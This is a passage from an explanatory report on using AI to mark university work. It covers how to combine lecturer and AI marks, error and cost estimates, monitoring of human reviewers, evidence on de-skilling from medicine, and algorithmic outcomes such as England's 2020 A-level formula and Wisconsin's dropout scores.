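A department can also have the lecturer and the AI mark separately, with neither seeing the other's result, and send scripts to another lecturer when the two marks differ widely. ai@cam (2026), the University of Cambridge's AI initiative, describes this as one of the more promising uses to come out of the OpRaise project, with AI as a "second pair of eyes" and a person always setting the final mark. *Assessing Instructor-AI Cooperation for Grading Essay-Type Questions in an Introductory Sociology Course* (2025) similarly recommends AI as a "second grader" that flags scripts for another look, because GPT models' scores on 70 handwritten exams correlated strongly with the instructor's but discrepancies remained.

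The comparison can catch a slip by the lecturer, such as a missed page, as well as a mistake by the AI. It can't catch an error they share. The right mark cancels out when one mark is subtracted from the other:

lecturer's mark − AI's mark = lecturer's error − AI's error

If both give a fluent but shallow essay eight marks too many, the gap is zero and nobody looks again.

Mark compression also causes false alarms. Under the invented rule from earlier, the AI's mark is only 0.6 times as far from 60 as the essay's true mark, so the two marks differ by 0.4 times the true mark's distance from 60. If the department reviews every essay on which the AI and the lecturer differ by more than five marks, it will reread every essay to which the lecturer gave 73 or more, or 47 or less, even if the lecturer marked them all perfectly. It could avoid this by comparing each AI mark with the one the AI usually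 gives to work of that standard.

This arrangement requires a full human marking plus the rereads, so it saves time only where it replaces a second human marker. The person who rereads a script should see neither mark, because otherwise they may choose a mark halfway between the two.

AI can also check markers rather than single scripts. Suppose a department shares out its scripts at random, and the gap between a marker's mark and the AI's typically varies by eight marks from script to script. Over 100 scripts, the average gap varies by only about 8/√100, or 0.8 marks. If one marker averages four marks below the AI while the other markers average zero, that marker is probably harsh. The AI's leniency doesn't matter, because it affects every marker's average equally. An AI that is too inconsistent to mark a single essay can still be useful for checking markers. Ofqual, which doesn't allow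 AI as the sole marker, is particularly supportive of work on AI for quality assurance.

### Letting the AI choose what a person reads

Larger savings are possible only if the department returns some scripts without a lecturer reading them. It then needs a way to find the scripts whose marks are most likely to be wrong.

One method is to have the AI report its confidence and send every script below a cut-off to a lecturer, who marks it from scratch. This works only if the AI is wrong more often when it is less confident, and Ofqual warns that confidence measures don't necessarily reflect accuracy. A department can test this by comparing the AI's error rates above and below the cut-off on scripts that lecturers have already marked. If the rates are similar, choosing scripts by confidence is no better than choosing them at random. Yeadon and colleagues suggest referring low-confidence cases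 in handwritten and visual physics work, where the AI may have misread what is on the page.

Another method is to have several models mark the same work and refer the answers they disagree on most to a person. Yeadon and colleagues tested this with five models on 1,151 school and textbook physics questions, most of them worth one or two marks. The 20% of answers with the widest disagreement contained 59% of the total marking error, and the top 5% contained 19%. If a person marked that 20%, the models' average error on the rest would be 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% for the whole set.

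The method worked much less well on other physics work. The correlation between the models' disagreement and their error was 0.85 for the school and textbook questions, 0.40 for university exam questions, 0.13 for plots and −0.28 for essays. When a question has one right answer and two models give different marks, at least one of them must be wrong. But marks of 61, 64 and 66 for the same essay may all be reasonable. Referring the disagreements was no better than choosing at random for plots, and worse than random for essays. The models marked plots well, so good marking doesn't guarantee that disagreement will reveal the remaining mistakes. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that holistic work needs full human marking, or moderation after the marking.

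### Why several models can agree on the wrong mark

All five models gave full marks to 13 physics answers that human markers had given zero. These were typically calculations with sensible units and tidy scientific notation but the wrong number. All five also gave zero to nine answers that human markers had given full marks. In one, the answer was 9.361 yards and the textbook's solution was 9.4. Giving the models the correct solution reduced the 13 cases to two but raised the nine to 12, apparently because the models became stricter about answers that didn't match it. A rule that sends answers to a person based on how much the models disagree would send all of these last, because the models agreed on them.

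We can think of each model's mark as the sum of three parts:

model's mark = right mark + error shared by all the models + that model's own error

Subtracting one model's mark from another's removes the first two parts and leaves only the difference between the models' own errors, so disagreement between the models gives no information about the error they share.

Suppose three models each put 20% of essays in the wrong band. If their errors are unrelated, all three will be wrong on 0.2³ of the essays, or 0.8%, so their agreement is strong evidence that a band is right. If they always make the same mistakes, all three will be wrong on 20%, and their agreement adds nothing to one model's result. OpRaise's models made similar mistakes, so they were much closer to the second case.

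### Checking a sample

A department can instead have lecturers mark a random sample without seeing the AI's marks. This takes little staff time and does not depend on the AI detecting its own errors. But it corrects only the errors in the sample. If 200 of 1,000 scripts are in the wrong band, a random sample of 50 will contain about ten of them, and about 190 will go out uncorrected.

A sample is more useful for deciding whether to release the marks. Ten errors in 50 scripts suggest a true error rate between 10% and 34%, which is high enough to justify marking everything by hand. Finding no errors in 50 scripts is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%, or about 60 scripts in 1,000. The department should decide how many errors it will accept before it checks the sample, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept almost any result to meet the deadline.

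### What the arrangements cost for 1,000 scripts

This invented example compares three arrangements for 1,000 scripts, of which the AI puts 200 in the wrong band. That is generous to the AI by OpRaise's results, which would give between 370 and 650. The other assumptions are:

- A lecturer takes 15 minutes to read a script and choose a band, and five minutes to write comments. If the AI drafts the comments, checking them takes two minutes.
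- A lecturer who has not seen the AI's mark chooses the wrong band for 10% of scripts.
- Setting up and running the AI takes no staff time.

Without AI, lecturers would spend 333 hours and put 100 scripts in the wrong band.

**Reviewing every AI mark.** Lecturers spend five minutes on each script with the AI's mark in front of them. They correct half of the AI's 200 wrong bands, in line with the Greek experiment, and wrongly change 5% of its 800 right ones, as the best group of Singapore maths teachers did. That leaves 140 scripts in the wrong band, 100 that the lecturers failed to correct and 40 that they wrongly changed.

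**Marking first and rereading the differences.** A lecturer chooses a band for every script, and the AI marks separately and drafts the comments. If the bands differ, a second lecturer rereads the script without seeing either band, and the second lecturer's band is final. If the first lecturer's errors and the AI's are unrelated, both are wrong on 20 scripts and choose the same wrong band on ten of them, so those ten errors go unnoticed. The bands differ on 270 scripts, and the second lecturer gets 27 of those wrong.

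**Referring the disagreements.** Several models mark all 1,000 scripts. Lecturers then mark from scratch the 200 on which the models disagree most, and the marks for the other 800 go out without a lecturer reading the scripts. For short answers, the 200 include 59% of the scripts that the models put in the wrong band, assuming the physics result for single questions also holds for whole scripts. For essays, they include 20%, the same as a random sample of 200 would. Lecturers put 20 of the 200 in the wrong band.

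| Arrangement | Staff hours | Scripts left in the wrong band |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 333 | 100 |
| Reviewing every AI mark | 83 | 140 |
| Marking first and rereading the differences | 351 | 37 |
| Referring the disagreements, short answers | 57 | 102 |
| Referring the disagreements, essays | 57 | 180 |

Five-minute reviews save three-quarters of the time but leave more errors than lecturers would make alone. Reading every script properly before approving the mark, at 17 minutes each, would take 283 hours and save only 50, so the lecturers face Jisc's dilemma.

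Having lecturers mark first gives by far the most accurate marks, for slightly more time than the department spends now. This result depends heavily on the lecturers and the AI making unrelated errors. If the AI repeated half of the lecturers' 100 mistakes, the total time would fall to 333 hours because fewer scripts would need rereading, but 70 scripts would stay in the wrong band. Scripts that cause disagreement are also probably harder to judge, so the second lecturer may be wrong about them more than 10% of the time.

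For short answers, referring the disagreements to lecturers works about as well as having lecturers do all the marking, and takes about a sixth of the time. For essays, it takes 57 hours and reduces the errors from 200 to 180. In both cases, 800 students get a mark for work that no lecturer has read, which may be acceptable for a weekly quiz but not for a dissertation.

### What to record

A department won't know its own error rates until it measures them. Ofqual says monitoring should cover the whole marking process, including how well people and AI work together, so testing the software alone isn't enough.

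The override rate, the share of AI marks that reviewers change, is the easiest thing to log. In the example, five-minute reviewers change 14% of the bands and leave 140 scripts wrong. They would also have changed 14% if the AI had put 140 scripts in the wrong band and they had corrected every one, leaving none wrong. The rate is more informative when the log also includes the size and direction of each change and who made it. If the rate falls from 14% to 3% over a term while the software and the assignments stay the same, reviewers have probably stopped checking the marks.

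Review times can show that a lecturer approved a mark without reading the work. For example, nobody can read a 2,000-word essay properly in 40 seconds. A long review time is much weaker evidence that the lecturer read the essay, because they may have left it open on screen while doing something else.

Where lecturers judge first, the system should save their mark before it reveals the AI's. Student Voice AI similarly suggests keeping the educator's initial notes, the edits to the draft and the final feedback together. If lecturers move their final marks towards the AI's just as far when the AI is wrong as when it is right, they are deferring to it rather than learning from it.

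A department can test its reviewers directly by planting errors. It takes copies of last year's scripts on which two lecturers agreed, gives some a wrong AI mark and mixes them all into the queue. Using old scripts keeps the false marks away from current students. The errors should be as small as real ones, perhaps six marks rather than 30, and should go in both directions. Some of the old scripts should carry the right mark, to show how often reviewers change correct marks. Reviewers should know that the department does this, but not which scripts are planted.

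The test needs a fair number of scripts. If reviewers catch 30 of 50 planted errors, their true detection rate is probably between 45% and 74%. If they catch 6 of 10, it could be from 26% to 88%, which is too wide to tell a careful team from a careless one.

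## Does relying on AI erode the skill of judging?

A person reviewing an AI's marks cannot tell whether they are right without being able to mark the work unaided. If reviewing makes lecturers worse at marking, human oversight will weaken the longer a university uses AI to mark. No study appears to have measured whether this happens to teachers. The closest evidence comes from medicine, where one study found that doctors' unaided performance fell after AI was introduced and two others found no decline.

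### Four kinds of de-skilling

People use "de-skilling" for four different losses, and a university could suffer one without the others.

Experienced lecturers may lose their skill at judging work because they stop using it. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how this happens in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who then has to handle the hardest situations with less practice because the routine work is gone. For example, if a lecturer used to mark 120 essays a year and now marks only the 24 that the software flags as difficult, she no longer sees the 96 ordinary essays that reminded her what a 55 or a 65 looks like. She needs that comparison to mark the difficult ones.

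New lecturers may never acquire the skill of judging. Bainbridge noticed that supervisors of automated plants in her day had learned by running the plants by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. Most of the Greek teachers who reviewed wrong marks had presumably also learned to mark without AI. Lecturers who have only approved AI-generated marks might catch fewer errors than those teachers did.

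A department can lose its shared sense of standards even if its lecturers all stay in practice. Lecturers learn what a 68 means partly by marking the same scripts, disagreeing and explaining their marks. Ofqual describes exam markers as communities of practice and asks how people would maintain a common understanding of what an exam assesses if automated systems replaced most of them. AI can also hide the loss. Suppose two lecturers would give an essay 58 and 68, but both see an AI's mark of 62 and give it half the weight. Their marks become 60 and 65, which halves the gap although neither lecturer understands the standard any better.

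Finally, an employer can redesign a job so that it no longer needs the skill. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), the founding text of labour process theory, Harry Braverman argued that managers separate the planning of skilled work from the doing of it, so that a few people plan and cheaper workers follow their instructions. A university could do this by having a small central team write the rubrics and prompts, then paying reviewers by the hour to approve the results. Its lecturers could still judge an essay, but the university would no longer pay them to do so. Critics replied that Braverman underestimated how far workers resist such changes and how often new technology creates skilled work. Both points apply here, since unions such as UCU object to AI that deskills academic jobs, and someone has to test the software. But extra marking practice, which might help lecturers whose skills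 are rusty, would not help those who have lost their jobs.

### What lecturers learn by marking

Marking shows lecturers what their students have misunderstood. If 30 of 120 history essays treat a newspaper report as neutral fact, the lecturer can add a class on sources and rewrite next year's question. An AI could count those essays if someone thought to ask, but a lecturer who has read them also knows how the students went wrong. Naomi Winstone, an educational psychologist at the University of Surrey, says in Times Higher Education's *Academics risk ‘losing craft of feedback’ if outsourced to AI* (2026) that assessment is one of the most important sources of feedback teachers get on their own teaching.

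Schools similarly benefit from teachers who work as examiners each summer. These teachers learn to apply a mark scheme to hundreds of unfamiliar answers, and Ofqual warns that less of this expertise would return to classrooms if AI replaced them as examiners. Exam boards would also have fewer people to call on if the software failed during the marking season.

Lecturers also learn to write feedback by writing it. In *The care-full craft of feedback in an age of generative AI* (*Assessment & Evaluation in Higher Education*), Winstone, Gravett and colleagues (2026) treat feedback as a professional craft that goes beyond comments to include conversations in class, thinking about who will read the comments, and building enough trust for the student to act on them. AI can produce comments almost instantly, but on this view a university that equates comments with feedback returns to an idea that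 about 20 years of research had moved away from. They warn of "stagnation in educators' skill in the craft of feedback". Winstone does see a use for AI in drawing together the comments a student has received from different lecturers over a degree.

This argument is about a possible loss, which the paper does not measure. How much lecturers would lose depends on how they write feedback now. Human feedback in OpRaise's sample averaged between 100 and 200 words, and a lecturer who fills those with stock phrases isn't practising much skill. Still, when the lecturer marks first and the AI drafts the comments, the lecturer keeps practising judgement but gets less practice at explaining it to a particular student.

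OpRaise also warns that once a university has moved staff and money away from marking, it may struggle to return to it, or even to keep collecting the good human marks it needs to check the AI. Without skilled markers, the university could therefore find it hard both to discover that a system is faulty and to replace it.

### Doctors before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight possible growths on the screen. After that, the clinics used the software on some days and not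 on others. The study compares the detection rate in examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the software arrived with the rate in those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors who carried out these 1,443 examinations had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination stayed the same.

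The study had no comparison group of clinics that carried on without AI, so another change that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the earlier one. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. The rate also fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as it would if their earlier rates had been high by chance. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, cautions against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

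The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software had raised detection by about a fifth. A few months before, the Polish doctors had found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations without AI. If they had become worse only at working without it, they should have found adenomas in about 34% of examinations with it. They found them in 25.3%, which is below even their earlier unaided rate, although that difference could be due to chance. Perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas, or the software helped less than it had in the trial. The doctors may also have been looking less carefully, whether or not the software was on. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made them less motivated and focused, which would be a lapse of attention more than a loss of skill.

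A later Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find a similar fall. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The study counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only the changes over time, not the detection rates themselves, can be compared with the Polish figures.

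| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced Norwegian doctors did no better without AI than they had at the start. The small fall among experienced doctors was not statistically significant either. But a loss of skill is still possible in both groups. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors had gained about 17 months of practice by the final phase, which could have offset some loss of skill.

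Pedersen and colleagues suggest that timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had given it up, so the effect may be temporary. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) makes this less convincing as a full explanation. It followed a Japanese hospital that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. However, the study had no comparison group without access to AI, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill here too.

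Reviewers of this research have been cautious. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, describes the findings as inconsistent.

The loss of skill could be worse in marking than in colonoscopy, because a doctor using AI still carries out the whole examination, whereas a lecturer can approve a mark without reading the essay and so lose the practice entirely. But it could also be milder, because a lecturer can reread a paragraph as often as necessary, while a doctor has to notice a growth as the camera moves.

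### Beginners who learn with AI

AI can help beginners learn to judge. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical trainees at a Chinese hospital learned to recognise lung cancer on scans. After a lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. Some saw only the instructor's explanation, while others also saw an AI's outline of the suspicious area, its estimate of the chance of cancer and, in the first experiment, measurements such as size and density. The trainees then classified 30 new scans.

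In the first experiment, trainees who had learned with AI judged 71.0% of scans correctly when working without it, compared with 67.8% for those who had never used it. The difference is a modest 3.2 points (confidence interval 0.2 to 6.3). In the second, using AI for the first 15 scans improved trainees' accuracy on the next 15 without it. Both experiments tested learning over a short course, so they do not show what years of using AI would do. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) also reports better later results among doctors who trained with AI, but it covers only six.

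Other experiments have found the opposite. He et al. describe one in which maths students used a chatbot that gave complete solutions and did worse once they lost access to it. The Decoder reports an Anthropic study in which people who learned programming skills with AI scored 17% lower on a later test than those who learned without it. People who simply copied the AI's answers did worse than those who used it in other ways.

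He et al. think the results depend on what the AI provides and when. A learner who sees which features of a scan led to a prediction can start to connect features with diagnoses, but one who gets a finished answer before trying the problem can skip that step. Many new markers would also get the answer first, because their marking platform would open with a suggested mark, such as 62, already on the screen.

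The AI also has to be good enough to learn from. The AI in the lung experiments judged 25 of the 30 scans correctly, but OpRaise's models often chose the wrong band and marked the best essays too low. A beginner who learned from those marks might avoid giving Firsts.

People who learn from the same AI may also make the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how often committees of three trainees would be right if they decided by majority vote. Committees with no AI in the workshop or the test were right 70.5% of the time, 5.1 percentage points less than if their members' errors had been unrelated. Committees that had trained with AI were right 73.3% of the time, but the shortfall grew to 6.4 points. A department that trained everyone with the same AI might therefore get more accurate markers but benefit less from second marking.

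### What researchers have measured among teachers

The closest experiment with teachers is small and did not test marking. In *Beyond Scores*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 21 trainee teachers estimate how well secondary school students understood different maths topics, based on their test answers. The researchers compared these judgements with a statistical model's estimates on a scale from 0 to 1. One group of seven had no tool, a second had a tool that showed statistics about the students and questions, and a third also saw explanations of how the model reached its estimates.

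Between the first and second tests, the average error fell by 0.013 for trainees without the tool, 0.033 for those given the statistics and 0.063 for those given both the statistics and the explanations. Only the 0.063 fall was statistically significant, and the differences between the groups were not. The experiment also lasted only one session. Trainees with the tool appear to have kept it for the second test, so their results would not show what they could do alone.

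FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a ten-week experiment in which teachers used AI mainly to write lecture notes, assignments and exams. Average achievement did not change, but it fell among students whose teachers had previously got weaker results. The experiment did not test the teachers' marking, or what they could do once they stopped using the tool.

For now, a university that claims AI marking will ruin its lecturers' judgement is guessing, and so is one that claims it won't.

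### Which skills a university can afford to lose

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few lecturers would want to add up exam marks by hand again, and nobody is worse off because a spreadsheet does it. The same could be true of checking references or matching one-word answers to a key. A lecturer who spends the saved time talking to students may even become a better teacher.

A university can safely give up a skill if it can check the machine's work without that skill. It can test a spreadsheet formula on a few sums with known answers, and the formula will work the same way on other numbers. Essays can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge a new essay to tell whether an AI was right to give it 62. If AI became much more accurate than lecturers, they would need to check fewer marks, but the department would still need some people who could judge an essay unaided.

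Reviewing an AI's marks is a skill in its own right. A good reviewer knows the AI's tendencies, such as compressing marks into a narrow range, and checks most carefully where it tends to make mistakes. Training may help. In a study by He and colleagues, two groups of trainees saw AI predictions during a test. Those who had also learned with AI rejected 15.5% of the correct predictions, compared with 22.8% for those who had not. Both groups rejected about two-thirds of the wrong predictions. So the trainees who had learned with AI were better at recognising when it was right, and no more likely to accept its errors. But they had learned this while learning to read scans, which suggests that reviewing adds to the skill of judging rather than replacing it.

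### A study that could settle the question

A better study would test how well lecturers mark without AI, before their department adopts it and again a year or two later. It would give the same tests to lecturers who carry on marking by hand, with the researchers assigning lecturers to the two groups at random. At each test, everyone would mark new essays without seeing any AI marks, and the researchers would compare their marks with the average from a panel of experienced markers. Half the lecturers would mark one set of essays first and half would start with the other, in case one set is harder.

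The effect of AI is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

effect = (AI group's error after − before) − (comparison group's error after − before)

Suppose the AI group's average error rises from 4.8 marks to 5.4, while the comparison group's falls from 4.8 to 4.5 because its lecturers have had another year of practice. The effect is 0.6 − (−0.3), or 0.9 marks. Without the comparison group, the measured effect would have been only 0.6 marks, because it would have left out the improvement that the AI group could have expected from another year of marking by hand.

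Such a study is feasible. If each lecturer marks 30 essays per test, and the effect of the year varies by about a mark from one lecturer to another, roughly 30 lecturers in each group could detect an average effect of one mark. At 15 minutes an essay, the two tests would take 900 hours of lecturers' time in total. Detecting an effect of half a mark would take about four times as many lecturers.

Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which everyone works both with and without AI, in random order. These trials are better suited to studying a temporary loss of attention than a lasting loss of skill, because lecturers who used AI first would carry any lasting loss into the period without it. A third test, a few months after the AI group had stopped using AI, would help distinguish a lasting loss from a temporary one.

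New lecturers need a separate study because they have no marking skill to lose yet. Half could learn to mark with AI and half without, as in the lung experiments, and then all of them could mark the same essays unaided. Researchers could also study shared standards by comparing how closely the lecturers in each group agreed on their unaided marks.

### Keeping the skill in use

A department doesn't need to wait for such a study to keep its lecturers in practice. The simplest way is for every lecturer to mark some work without AI each term. Twenty scripts at 15 minutes each would take five hours, plus the time to write comments. Nobody knows how many scripts a lecturer needs to mark to stay in practice, so 20 is only a starting point. The department should choose the scripts at random, because a lecturer who marks only the difficult ones has the problem that Bainbridge described.

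Experienced lecturers who record a mark before they see the AI's get practice at judging and are protected from anchoring on the AI's mark. New lecturers need more practice. They could mark full sets of scripts by hand for their first year or two, and compare their marks with an experienced colleague's, before they start reviewing an AI's. AI could help train them by pointing out passages they had overlooked, once they had committed to a mark.

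To maintain shared standards, lecturers could meet a few times a year to mark the same scripts without AI and discuss the differences. They could also write the feedback for those scripts themselves, which would keep some of the craft that Winstone and colleagues want to protect. These meetings wouldn't stop a university from redesigning the job around cheaper reviewers. Preventing that would take commitments on staffing and on who does the marking.

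These remedies also cost money every year, while the harm they prevent may take years to appear. Ofqual warns that if teachers learned to assess through professional development instead of paid examining, schools might give the training a low priority, or funding might end after the initial enthusiasm. A department can reduce this risk by using the randomly chosen scripts to decide whether the AI's marks are good enough to release, because it then cannot cut the marking practice without also losing its check on the AI.

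## What happens when algorithms set or predict student outcomes?

A teacher's judgement protects a student only if it can change the result. In summer 2020, teachers in England proposed about 718,000 A-level grades. A formula lowered 39% of them, and the teachers could not restore the original grades. Staff still make the decision, at least formally, when software predicts which students will drop out or estimates whether AI wrote a student's work.

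### England's A-level formula

A levels are the exams that many English students take at 18, and universities use the grades to choose whom to admit. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards a grade for every student and a ranking of the class. Ofqual expected the teachers' grades to be generous, so it designed a formula that used the ranking and, except in small classes, ignored those grades.

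The formula appears in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). It predicts the share of a school's students in a subject who should get a particular grade or better:

P = c + r(q − p)

- c is the share of the school's students who got that grade or better in recent years.
- q is the share we would expect this year if the students did as well as others across the country with similar GCSE results.
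- p is the same expectation for the school's earlier students.
- r is the share of students whose earlier results the exam boards could find, taking the lower of the figures for this year and the past.

The prediction for each class started from the school's past results and rose if that year's class had better GCSEs than earlier classes. The exam boards then went down the teachers' ranking, awarding the top grade until its predicted share was used up, then the next grade, and so on. Finally, they adjusted the grade boundaries nationally to keep each subject's results close to a national prediction. A student's own GCSEs affected their grade only through the prediction for the whole class.

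A hypothetical small school shows what this could do to an able student. It has 20 history students this year and had 60 over the previous three years. None of the 60 got an A*, the top grade, and four got an A. All 60 had middling GCSEs, as do 19 of this year's students. The other student, whom the teacher ranks first and gives an A*, has GCSEs in the top tenth nationally. In the subject Ofqual uses as an illustration, 36.1% of students with GCSEs like hers got an A*, compared with 0.5% of students with GCSEs like her classmates'.

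For an A*, c is 0 and p is 0.5%. The value of q is (36.1 + 19 × 0.5) / 20, or about 2.3%. If the exam boards have everyone's GCSE results, r is 1 and P is 0 + (2.3 − 0.5), or 1.8%. One student is 5% of a class of 20, so the school gets an A* only if P is at least half that, 2.5%. Unless the national adjustment raises her grade, the student gets an A, however good her work was. If a classmate had equally good GCSEs, P would be 3.6% and she would get her A*.

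The exam would have given her the chance to earn an A*, though she might not have, since most students with her GCSEs didn't.

### Small classes and the case for the formula

A school's past results are a poor guide to the grades of a class of four, so Ofqual gave the formula less weight for small classes. It measured class size with the harmonic mean of this year's entry and the past entry, an average that is closer to the smaller number. Below 5, students received the grades their teachers had given them. Above 15, the formula alone determined how many of each grade a class received. In between, the exam boards combined the two, giving them equal weight at 10.

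Using teachers' grades for small classes helped the students in them, because those grades were generous. In Latin, the share of students with an A or better was 19.7 percentage points above the national prediction, compared with 0.4 points in maths. Ofqual had considered lowering grades in larger classes to compensate, but decided that this would be unfair. Compared with 2019, the share of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 points at independent schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges. Ofqual points out that results for different types of school vary in a normal year too, but the colleges' larger classes are probably part of the reason for the gap.

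The process lowered 39.1% of teachers' A-level grades, left 58.7% unchanged and raised 2.2%. Most reductions were by one grade, but about 25,000 were by two or more.

The formula had advantages. Teachers had proposed an A or better for 37.7% of entries, compared with about 25% in 2019, so accepting their grades would have been unfair to students in other years. In tests on earlier results, Ofqual found the formula about as accurate as normal exam marking, assuming teachers ranked their students correctly. It also concluded that the formula did not favour any social group. Ofqual's *Differences between CAGs and final grades by socio-economic group* (2020) reports that, relative to their teachers' grades, better-off students lost more than poorer ones at A and A*, while poorer students lost more at lower grades.

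But a method can be fair to groups and still be wrong about many of the people in them. The history student's result, for example, came from a correct calculation about her school.

### Why publishing the method did not help students challenge it

Ofqual was unusually open. It consulted the public beforehand and received 12,623 responses (Ofqual, 2020). It published the formula, with a worked example, when students got their results. The history student could have checked the arithmetic and found no mistake. Her objection would have been that other people's results were poor evidence about her, and the formula could not take better evidence into account. She also had no exam script to re-mark.

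The British government's AI principles, which Ofqual lists in its working paper on marking, separate "contestability and redress" from transparency. A result is contestable if someone can bring evidence against it to a person with the power to change it. The 2020 grades could be explained, but they were not contestable in this sense.

Ofqual tried to add a route for appeals after students had received their grades. On 15 August it published criteria for using mock exam results and then retracted them, according to a UK Parliament committee transcript. Students could also take exams that autumn (Ofqual, *Standardising grades in summer 2020*, 2020), but most university courses would have started by then.

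On 17 August, Ofqual abandoned the formula. AQA, an exam board, told students in *Summer results* (2020) that they would receive their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. Gavin Williamson, then education secretary, said there were more serious inconsistencies than an appeals process could resolve, according to HuffPost's *England U-Turns On A-Levels And GCSEs As Ofqual Bins Algorithm*. He had a point, because the process had lowered about 281,000 A-level grades, and appeals against only a tenth of them would have given reviewers about 28,000 cases in the few weeks before university.

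The reversal helped students like the one in the example, but it also left all the generous teacher grades in place. Ofqual might have avoided this trade-off by letting teachers identify exceptional students and provide evidence before it issued the results.

Jon Coles, a former senior education official, told Britain's Covid inquiry that he had warned Williamson in advance of "serious unfairness" to hundreds of thousands of young people. According to Tes, Coles said Williamson had told him he might be right but it was too late to do anything. Williamson told the inquiry that he did not recall saying this.

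It was hard to establish afterwards who was responsible. In a hearing transcript published by the UK Parliament, the chair of the education committee summed up Ofqual's defence as "Not me, guv". He took Ofqual to be saying that it had done what ministers asked, that the algorithm was fair, and that the public would not accept grades for exams nobody had taken. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, replied that Ofqual accepted its share of the responsibility.

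### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Schools use early-warning systems to identify students who may need help, not to set grades. Wisconsin ran one of the best-studied examples, the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), from 2012 to 2023.

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) used a statistical model to give each student, aged about 11 to 15, a score from 0 to 100 for the chance of graduating from high school on time. Its inputs included the student's attendance, suspensions, changes of school and test scores, along with the school they attended and characteristics such as race and family income. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, a student was "high risk" if the score plus its margin of error was below 78.5. The margin was usually about three points, so a student with 74 was high risk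 and one with 76 was moderate risk.

School counsellors used the labels mainly to decide which new high school students to see first. The department recommended starting with the high-risk group but didn't require it, and described the score as "a starting point for inquiry". A counsellor therefore had the authority to ignore a label, and could talk to the student before doing anything.

Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, checked the predictions for about 215,000 students. Nearly 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk. The labels separated students by risk, since high-risk students were about ten times as likely as low-risk students not to graduate on time. But most high-risk students still graduated on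 time, some perhaps because the label brought them help.

### False alarms and race

The news site The Markup investigated the system under the headline "False Alarm". Its *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023) summarises the investigation as finding that the algorithms "don't work" and may harm how educators see students of colour. Perdomo and colleagues found that the scores were more accurate for non-White students than for White students. These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate two ways of counting false alarms.

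The graduation rates in this hypothetical example are close to those of White and Black students in Wisconsin in 2019–20, and the other numbers are made up.

| | Group with a 94% graduation rate | Group with a 75% graduation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Students with a high-risk label | 60 | 400 |
| Students with the label who graduate | 45 | 260 |
| Share of labels that are false alarms | 75% | 65% |
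| Share of all graduates who had the label | 5% | 35% |

The fourth row shows how far a counsellor can trust a label, and the system does slightly better for the second group on this measure. The last row matters to students who will graduate, because those in the second group are seven times as likely to be wrongly labelled. Even a perfectly calibrated score would usually produce such a gap when one group has a much higher dropout rate.

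The real scores were unfair in a different way, because they were too pessimistic, especially for White students. Among students who really had an 80% chance of graduating, White students typically scored about 35 and non-White students about 60. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would have reached White students before non-White students who needed help just as much.

### Did the warnings help?

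Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design to estimate whether the labels improved graduation rates. They compared students just below the cut-off, who were labelled high-risk, with almost identical students just above it, who were labelled moderate-risk. If the high-risk label led to useful help, the students just below the cut-off should have graduated at a higher rate.

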